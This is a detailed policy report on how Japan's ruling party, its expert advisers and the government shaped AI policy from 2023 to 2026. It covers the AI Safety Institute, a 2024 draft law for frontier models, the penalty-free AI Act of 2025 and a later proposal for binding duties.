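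Later plans have described their aims more explicitly than their funding. When the expert panel discussed the outline of the first basic plan in November 2025, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka pointed out that it gave no investment figures, and he asked for amounts and periods. In April 2026 the panel was still discussing how to set investment targets. The revised plan of 14 July 2026 treats computing power, data and a stable electricity supply as national infrastructure, so the party's 2023 request has become a standing part of policy.

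### The experts on both sides

Of the council's eight original members, Matsuo and Kitano had already worked with the project team as speakers, and Okada had worked with it as a drafter. The other five were Kawahara; Arisa Ema, who studies AI and society at the University of Tokyo; Shinichi Yamaguchi, who researches disinformation; Yohei Sadoshima, who runs Cork, a company that represents authors; and Kunihiro Tanaka, who heads the cloud company Sakura Internet.

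All eight joined the sixteen-member AI expert panel in September 2025, although Kitano had not appeared on the council's attendance lists since September 2023. By then, at least five of the panel's sixteen members had spoken to the party's team or written for it.

| Expert | Work with the party | Government panels |
|---|---|---|
| Yutaka Matsuo | Speaker, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Chair of the council, the AI study group and the expert panel |
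| Hiroaki Kitano | Speaker, 2023 | Council, expert panel |
| Atsushi Okada | Working group, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Council, expert panel |
| Ren Ito | Speaker for Stability AI, 2023 | Expert panel, as co-founder of Sakana AI |
| Naoto Ikegai | Speaker, 2024; working group, 2024 and 2026 | AI study group, expert panel |
| Keiji Tonomura | Working group, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | AI study group |

Okada and Ikegai stand out because they advised the party and the government at the same time. Okada sat on the government's council in February 2024 while also belonging to the group of volunteers who presented a draft law to the party. Both men were on the expert panel when they helped with White Paper 2.0. They could explain the party's thinking to officials and the officials' constraints to the party. Their overlapping roles also make agreement between the party and the government less informative,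 since the same people may have supplied both opinions.

The experts did not necessarily get their advisory seats through the party. Matsuo had told the prime minister's capitalism council about language models eleven months before the project team existed, and he was a member of a government panel on competition in digital markets. Japan has few well-known AI researchers and technology lawyers, so a government looking for advisers in May 2023 would probably have found Matsuo, Kitano and Okada without the party's help. Work on the party's draft law more plausibly helped Tonomura and Ikegai, because the AI study group dealt with the same subject.

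The government also heard from people the party had left out. The study group included Yuka Kakinuma of an association of consumer advisers, according to *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

### The AI Safety Institute

The timing makes Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) look like the party's clearest success. In its urgent proposals of 14 December 2023, the party argued that the world was moving beyond rule-making to practical work on safety, and pointed to the new institutes in Britain and the United States. One week later, at the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 21 December, the government announced that Japan would have one too. It opened on 14 February 2024.

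But one week is very short for a decision that involved about a dozen ministries and agencies and five public research bodies. The British and American plans, which became public around Britain's AI safety summit in November, gave the government and the party the same model at the same time. The government and the party were probably working in parallel, and legislators may have known what was coming. The Cabinet Office traces the institute to an instruction from Kishida. Kimi Onoda, who became AI minister under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in October 2025, has instead linked it to Takaichi, who was science and technology minister when it opened.

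The same question arises over the institute's expansion. On 19 December 2025 the party published *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It asked the government to:

- increase the staff from 30 to 60, with Britain's institute as the benchmark
- have every ministry send staff on secondment
- let the institute pay specialists more than civil servants earn
- make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for it and provide stable funding
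- consider hosting an international AI summit soon

The party wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to test their most advanced models before release. It also wanted more capacity to evaluate cyberattacks and defences that use AI.

Four days later the cabinet adopted its first basic plan on AI, which also promised to roughly double the institute's staff and used Britain as the benchmark. The party cannot have caused this in four days. Onoda's predecessor, Minoru Kiuchi, had called strengthening the institute extremely important on 19 September, and Onoda said at a meeting on 4 November that she wanted to speed up work on it. At that meeting Ikegai proposed using foreign institutes' budgets and staffing as benchmarks, and Murakami said that AISI had fewer people than its British counterpart. The party's subcommittee heard from Murakami three weeks later. Its proposal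 calls for the government to make proper use of that year's supplementary budget, so at least some of the money was already available.

This sequence suggests that AISI's director and the government's advisers shaped the party's request at least as much as the party shaped the plan. The ruling party's support may still have mattered, particularly for secondments and pay, because an institute of 30 people has little power over other ministries. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office still described the doubling as planned. By then Takaichi had twice announced that Japan wanted to host an AI summit as early as possible, but Switzerland had already claimed 2027 and the United Arab Emirates 2028.

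### Matsuo's verdict and business ties

Matsuo assessed the policy at the council's meeting on 22 May 2024. He said in his slides that Japan had started from a difficult position but, in a phrase from board games such as shogi, had kept playing the best moves for a year. He cited as evidence the spending on computing, AISI, the business guidelines, the Hiroshima AI Process and support for Japanese models.

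These are things the government had done, and Matsuo did not show that they had worked. He was also judging a programme that he credited largely to the council he chaired. When he compared Japan's record with fifteen actions in Singapore's AI strategy, he credited Japan with several because the council had discussed them. Japan did move quickly, and within a year it had a council, guidelines and a safety institute, but it is much harder to establish whether these were the best moves. In a 2024 survey that the Cabinet Office cites, only 26.7% of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, against 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China, though one year of policy could not have changed that much. By November 2025 Matsuo was still saying that Japan had played the best moves so far, but he said it now needed a strategy with a clearer direction that dealt with the central issues.

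Matsuo's public advice was also close to his other work, as his slides of May 2024 show. As evidence that Japan supports start-ups, he cited a government target of about 110 billion yen for research-based start-ups and, beside it, the 23 companies his laboratory had fostered. Two of these had gone public and other companies had bought two more. Matsuo did not say whether any of the 23 had received public money. He also recommended help for AI start-ups expanding into Asia, and a scheme in which young founders would start by providing digital services to local firms, a pattern he had seen among his laboratory's companies. This experience is a good reason to ask for his advice, but companies from his laboratory could gain if the government took it.

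Matsuo's outside directorship at SoftBank raises a similar problem. His CVs of February 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 all list it, so he held the post when he first advised the party and throughout his first year as chair of the council. SoftBank was building its own language model and was the kind of company the government's computing subsidies were meant for. Tanaka's interest was even more direct, since Sakura Internet sells cloud computing and a remark in his place in the first set of minutes calls for cloud infrastructure able to run large language models.

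None of this shows that either man tailored his advice to suit a company. Matsuo asked for a better public research computer and for competition among several developers, which would not have favoured SoftBank in particular. He also listed the directorship in the CV that opened his slides for the party. The government's September 2025 list of the expert panel gave company titles for seven of the panel's sixteen members, but identified Matsuo only as a professor at the University of Tokyo, as the council's list had before it.

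## What became of the experts' draft law for the most powerful AI models?

The draft responsible AI law never became a bill. Japan now asks developers to do most of what the draft would have required, but through voluntary guidelines. The AI Act of 2025 has no penalties and no special duties for the most powerful models. In November 2026, a government working group proposed binding duties for companies with high-performance AI.

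### The draft of 16 February 2024

Five volunteers from the party's working group wrote the draft: the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai of Hitotsubashi University. They presented it to the AI project team as slides, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). The slides outlined a law and listed unsettled questions but contained no statutory articles.

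The volunteers argued that the European Union, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines to binding rules for "frontier" models, the most capable ones, while Japan still relied on soft law. They described two risks. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government cannot find out what data went into it or how secure it is. In the second, an American or European model causes trouble, and its developer, with limited time, deals first with the authorities that can compel it to answer. Japan then gets less information, and gets it later, even if the developer is acting in good faith.

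The law would have applied only to developers that the state had designated because of the scale and purpose of their models. It was not aimed at small models or start-ups and would not have banned a model for its content, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm of working group member Hiroyuki Sanbe. A designated developer would have had to set up systems to:

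- test AI for especially risky fields, using both its own staff and outsiders who try to make the model misbehave
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft
- have third parties look for flaws and report them
- tell users when generative AI is in use
- publish what its models can and cannot do
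- support research on AI's risks to society

The volunteers adapted this list from eight promises that 15 companies had made to the American government. They left out only the promise to develop AI to help solve society's greatest problems. Since the largest developers had already made the other seven promises, their main new burden would have been proving to the Japanese government that they were keeping them.

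The state would have set these duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would have written the detailed standards. Lawyers call this co-regulation. For instance, the law would have required safety tests, and industry would have decided their size and frequency. Japan already had a similar arrangement for large online platforms, which the volunteers cited as a model.

Designated developers would have reported regularly to the state or to a body such as AISI. The state would have reviewed the reports, heard from other interested parties, published its findings and, in some cases, asked for corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could have demanded further reports and inspected the developer's premises. The draft law included financial and criminal penalties to enforce these rules.

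The slides are inconsistent about what a developer could be punished for. On the detailed page, penalties cover breaches of the reporting duty and of government orders, but on the summary page they cover breaches of duties in general. Under the narrower version, a developer that skipped its safety tests and honestly reported this would apparently have faced a penalty only if it then ignored an order.

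The volunteers also left open whether the law should single out developers of foundation models. They had not settled how to measure scale, though they mentioned the number of parameters and the training data. Other undecided questions were whether developers should have to notify the state, what to do about a developer that didn't, whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan, and how large the fines should be. These points would largely have determined how strict the law was.

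### The party's request and the officials' paper

In April 2024 the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* asked the government to develop "the minimum necessary legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks". Its English summary refers to the "concept" of the volunteers' draft and reproduces an excerpt, but does not commit the party to the seven duties or to penalties. Voluntary risk assessment by companies was to remain the basis of Japan's AI policy.

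A month later, the officials of the AI Strategy Team gave the AI Strategy Council a paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). They had begun the survey behind it in November 2023, three months before the volunteers presented their draft, so the government was already working on the subject. For developers of large models, however, the officials described a design similar to the draft's. A law would set basic duties on risk and disclosure, including for foreign companies serving Japan, and AISI or a similar body would work out the details with industry. The officials recommended only that the government consider whether such a law was needed.

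The officials also doubted that a model's size would remain a reliable guide to its performance, and they suggested considering its uses as well. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models was 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. The American government's threshold for reporting was 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. The officials cited an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the general American one.

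The officials' arguments for and against a law were fairly evenly matched. Rules might reassure people and so encourage them to use AI. But compliance would cost money, companies might become overcautious, and Japan would find it hard to enforce its rules against foreign developers on the internet. The officials also feared that a regulator unable to see inside the models would become dependent on the companies it was meant to supervise.

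A separate part of the paper dealt with AI that people were likely to misuse. For such AI, the officials wanted the government to investigate cases of harm, publish the results and warn the public. The law that Parliament eventually passed was closer to this than to the volunteers' plan for large models.

Council members supported the paper on 22 May. According to the council's minutes, one member expected criticism mainly because people meant different things by "high risk", and wanted a more precise discussion. The order of speakers suggests this was Okada.

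### What members and companies argued

The AI study group took over the question in August 2024. Tonomura and Ikegai were members, and Okada attended from the council. The minutes do not attribute members' remarks, but at the first meeting one member proposed, in effect, a lighter version of the draft. Developers would report on how they managed risk, both regularly and after any serious incident, and the state would monitor them. The same member thought new legislation should otherwise be restrained for now.

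Another member said that when foreign companies were told about the government's guidelines, they turned to another topic once they heard there were no penalties. The member believed the major companies followed the guidelines anyway, but thought Japan should consider requiring them to provide information. A third feared that rules stricter than America's would remove the advantage of developing AI in Japan, and suggested a law with an expiry date or a fixed date for review.

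On 10 September the group heard from two Japanese AI companies, both of which opposed special rules for large models (*第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024)). Naohiro Furukawa, a lawyer at ABEJA, argued that the law should regulate uses because risk depends on how people use a model. He also saw little point in making developers disclose their safety tests without a common testing method, since nobody could compare the results. This was one of the draft's weak points, because the volunteers had left the testing standards to industry.

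Preferred Networks, which builds its own models, doubted that size was the right criterion when data quality increasingly mattered more. It also thought it unrealistic to expect foreign companies to give Japan information bearing on national security, even if Japanese law required it. If so, the law would burden domestic start-ups while the most important developers would not comply. The company, which would itself benefit, asked the government to promote Japanese models instead.

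The foreign companies disagreed among themselves two days later, as *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) records. Google wanted Japan to rely on existing laws, fill any gaps and regulate end uses. Meta's Japanese company objected to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. Microsoft proposed requiring developers of very high-risk models to notify the government, and operators of the data centres behind them to have a licence.

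Microsoft's plan addressed a question the volunteers had left open: how the state would learn of a developer that did not come forward. A data centre operator can see when a customer passes a threshold for computing power, even without knowing what is in the model. But a Japanese licence would not cover a data centre in another country. Microsoft also sells computing power and can afford to comply more easily than a small competitor.

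NTT wanted to start with guidelines and turn to law once there were documented cases of harm. Several members of the study group liked this step-by-step approach. Others replied that soft law alone was not effective enough, and one warned that exempting openly released models would create a loophole.

### The interim report and the AI Act of 2025

By 26 December 2024, the binding duties had been dropped. The draft interim report that the study group discussed that day called for state guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, along with legal provisions for the government to investigate problems and advise companies. According to the minutes, one member argued that penalties at this first stage would make people fixate on the exact content of each duty, and that it was better to stay flexible and consider the next step with experience. Another warned that AI might be completely different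 in three years and that the law's powers might not cover the new risks.

Later the same morning, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill, according to the minutes of the joint meeting (*AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024)). Matsuo, who chaired it, praised the plan for going beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law, because the government would have some power to investigate and could ask companies for information. Taira, attending as digital minister, recalled in his written statement the project team's aim of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country, but did not mention the draft law that the volunteers had presented to him ten months earlier.

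About 2,000 individuals and 38 organisations commented on the report over the next four weeks. Individuals wrote mostly about disinformation and regulation, while organisations often asked the government not to make investigations and certification too burdensome. Officials added some passages but said the substance had not changed, and the two panels approved the report on 4 February 2025, according to the minutes. The final text, which 総務省 (the communications ministry) also published, mentions the risk that people will use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the panels were aware of such dangers when they chose mostly voluntary measures.

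Parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, is really addressed to companies, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026). Under that article, companies are to make active use of AI and cooperate with government measures. The rest of the law is largely about the state. Article 4, for example, makes the national government responsible for "formulating and implementing" policy on AI research and use, in Japanese Law Translation's official English version.

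| | Draft responsible AI law (2024) | Interim report (2025) | AI Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of large foundation models | AI companies generally | Companies that develop, provide or use AI |
| Safety measures | Seven legal duties, with details left to industry | State guidelines, followed voluntarily | State guidelines, followed voluntarily |
| Information for the state | Regular compulsory reports | Cooperation with government surveys | General duty to cooperate, without penalty |
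| Government powers | Review, inspect, seek corrections, publish findings | Investigate, guide, advise, inform | Investigate, guide, advise, inform |
| Penalties | Financial and criminal | None proposed | None |

All seven of the draft's duties have counterparts in the Hiroshima AI Process's voluntary code of conduct, on which the government bases its guidelines. These duties include regular reporting, and from February 2025 developers could join an international scheme to report on how they follow the code. But Japan did not gain the power to inspect a developer or force it to answer.

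The less controversial part of the draft fared better. In it, the volunteers proposed that the state fund research, train and attract specialists, and strengthen AISI. The Act mainly supports research and use.

At the meeting on 4 February, one member said the past week's events showed the value of the government's planned surveys of AI companies. The member was probably thinking of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose new model had just attracted worldwide attention. DeepSeek's case was close to the volunteers' first scenario, a powerful model from outside the Hiroshima AI Process. Under the Act, the government can ask such a company for information and warn the public about it, but cannot punish it for refusing to answer.

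### Why the binding duties disappeared

The government's main explanation was that existing laws already cover much of the risk. This is convincing for medical devices and self-driving cars, which need official approval whether or not they contain AI. It is less so for the largest models, because the government's own officials had written in May 2024 that Japan had no binding law for large or high-risk AI of the kind planned in Europe and America.

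Japan's weak position in AI was another reason for caution. The government's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan, against $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI. But the outline also cited a KPMG survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, more than in the United States, Germany or China, and only 13% thought current rules made it safe to use. The government thus used public demand for regulation to justify a law that regulates very little. It may have hoped that some visible oversight would make people less wary.

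Politics in the United States had also changed. The legal scholar Habuka writes in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (2025) that major new rules seemed imminent in the large developed economies in early 2024. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that the volunteers had cited as evidence that America was moving towards binding rules. The revocation cannot have directly led the Japanese panels to accept a draft without binding duties, because they had already done so in December. By then they knew that Trump had won the election, and most of the companies at the September hearings had argued against new rules for developers. The revocation mainly weakened the volunteers' warning that Japan would be left alone without a law. Furukawa had told the study group even before the election that it was a misunderstanding to see the United States as regulating AI by law.

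Some of the criticism at the panels' meetings would have applied to the volunteers' draft too. One member wanted strict rules against AI-assisted consumer fraud, and another wanted ministries to check whether employers who used AI to select job applicants were obeying existing law. The draft's duties for a few developers of large models would have done little about either problem. Japan mainly gave up information about the most powerful models and a way to insist on getting it in an emergency.

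The Act does not rule out stricter legislation. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* describes it as a "fundamental law" that sets basic policy, and notes that Article 10 leaves room for more specific laws later. The interim report had recommended studying the rules further after the first measures were in place.

### Back to binding duties

In its first year the Act worked mainly through guidelines. The government adopted guidelines on the proper development and use of AI in December 2025, and ministries updated their separate guidelines for business in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers Group advised companies that the lack of penalties did not mean they had nothing to do, because the guidelines set the practical standard.

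Voluntary rules can still be unclear and burdensome. The government proposed a code on transparency and intellectual property that would ask providers of generative AI to follow each principle or explain why not. In draft comments of 26 January 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, asked which article of the Act the code was based on and what would count as a good enough explanation. It also wanted companies to be allowed to use their existing corporate reports for this purpose. In March the Cabinet Office was collecting complaints about rules that hinder the use of AI. The association began its submission with a member company's system for predicting behavioural symptoms in people with dementia, which it said was about 80% accurate.

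The party's language changed in May 2026, when AI White Paper 2.0 included a section on moving from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". MLex reported at the time that the party was proposing stronger oversight, though the heading could suggest that it had lost interest in binding rules. In July the government promised in its revised basic plan to review the Act actively and continually.

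On 11 November, the review's working group proposed the binding duties, with penalties for violations, and the government settled the outline of an amendment soon afterwards. The stated reasons for the amendment include the danger of AI escaping human control. The party had mentioned this danger in its 2024 white paper, but the study group had discussed it little.

Like the February 2024 draft, the proposal focuses on the most capable systems and backs duties with penalties. Okada and Ikegai, who helped write that draft, sit on the government's AI expert panel, so they could bring their ideas directly into the discussion. But AI had changed a great deal since the draft, and officials could have arrived at a similar plan without them. Until parliament passes an amendment, the government can investigate and advise developers of powerful models under the Act, but not penalise them.
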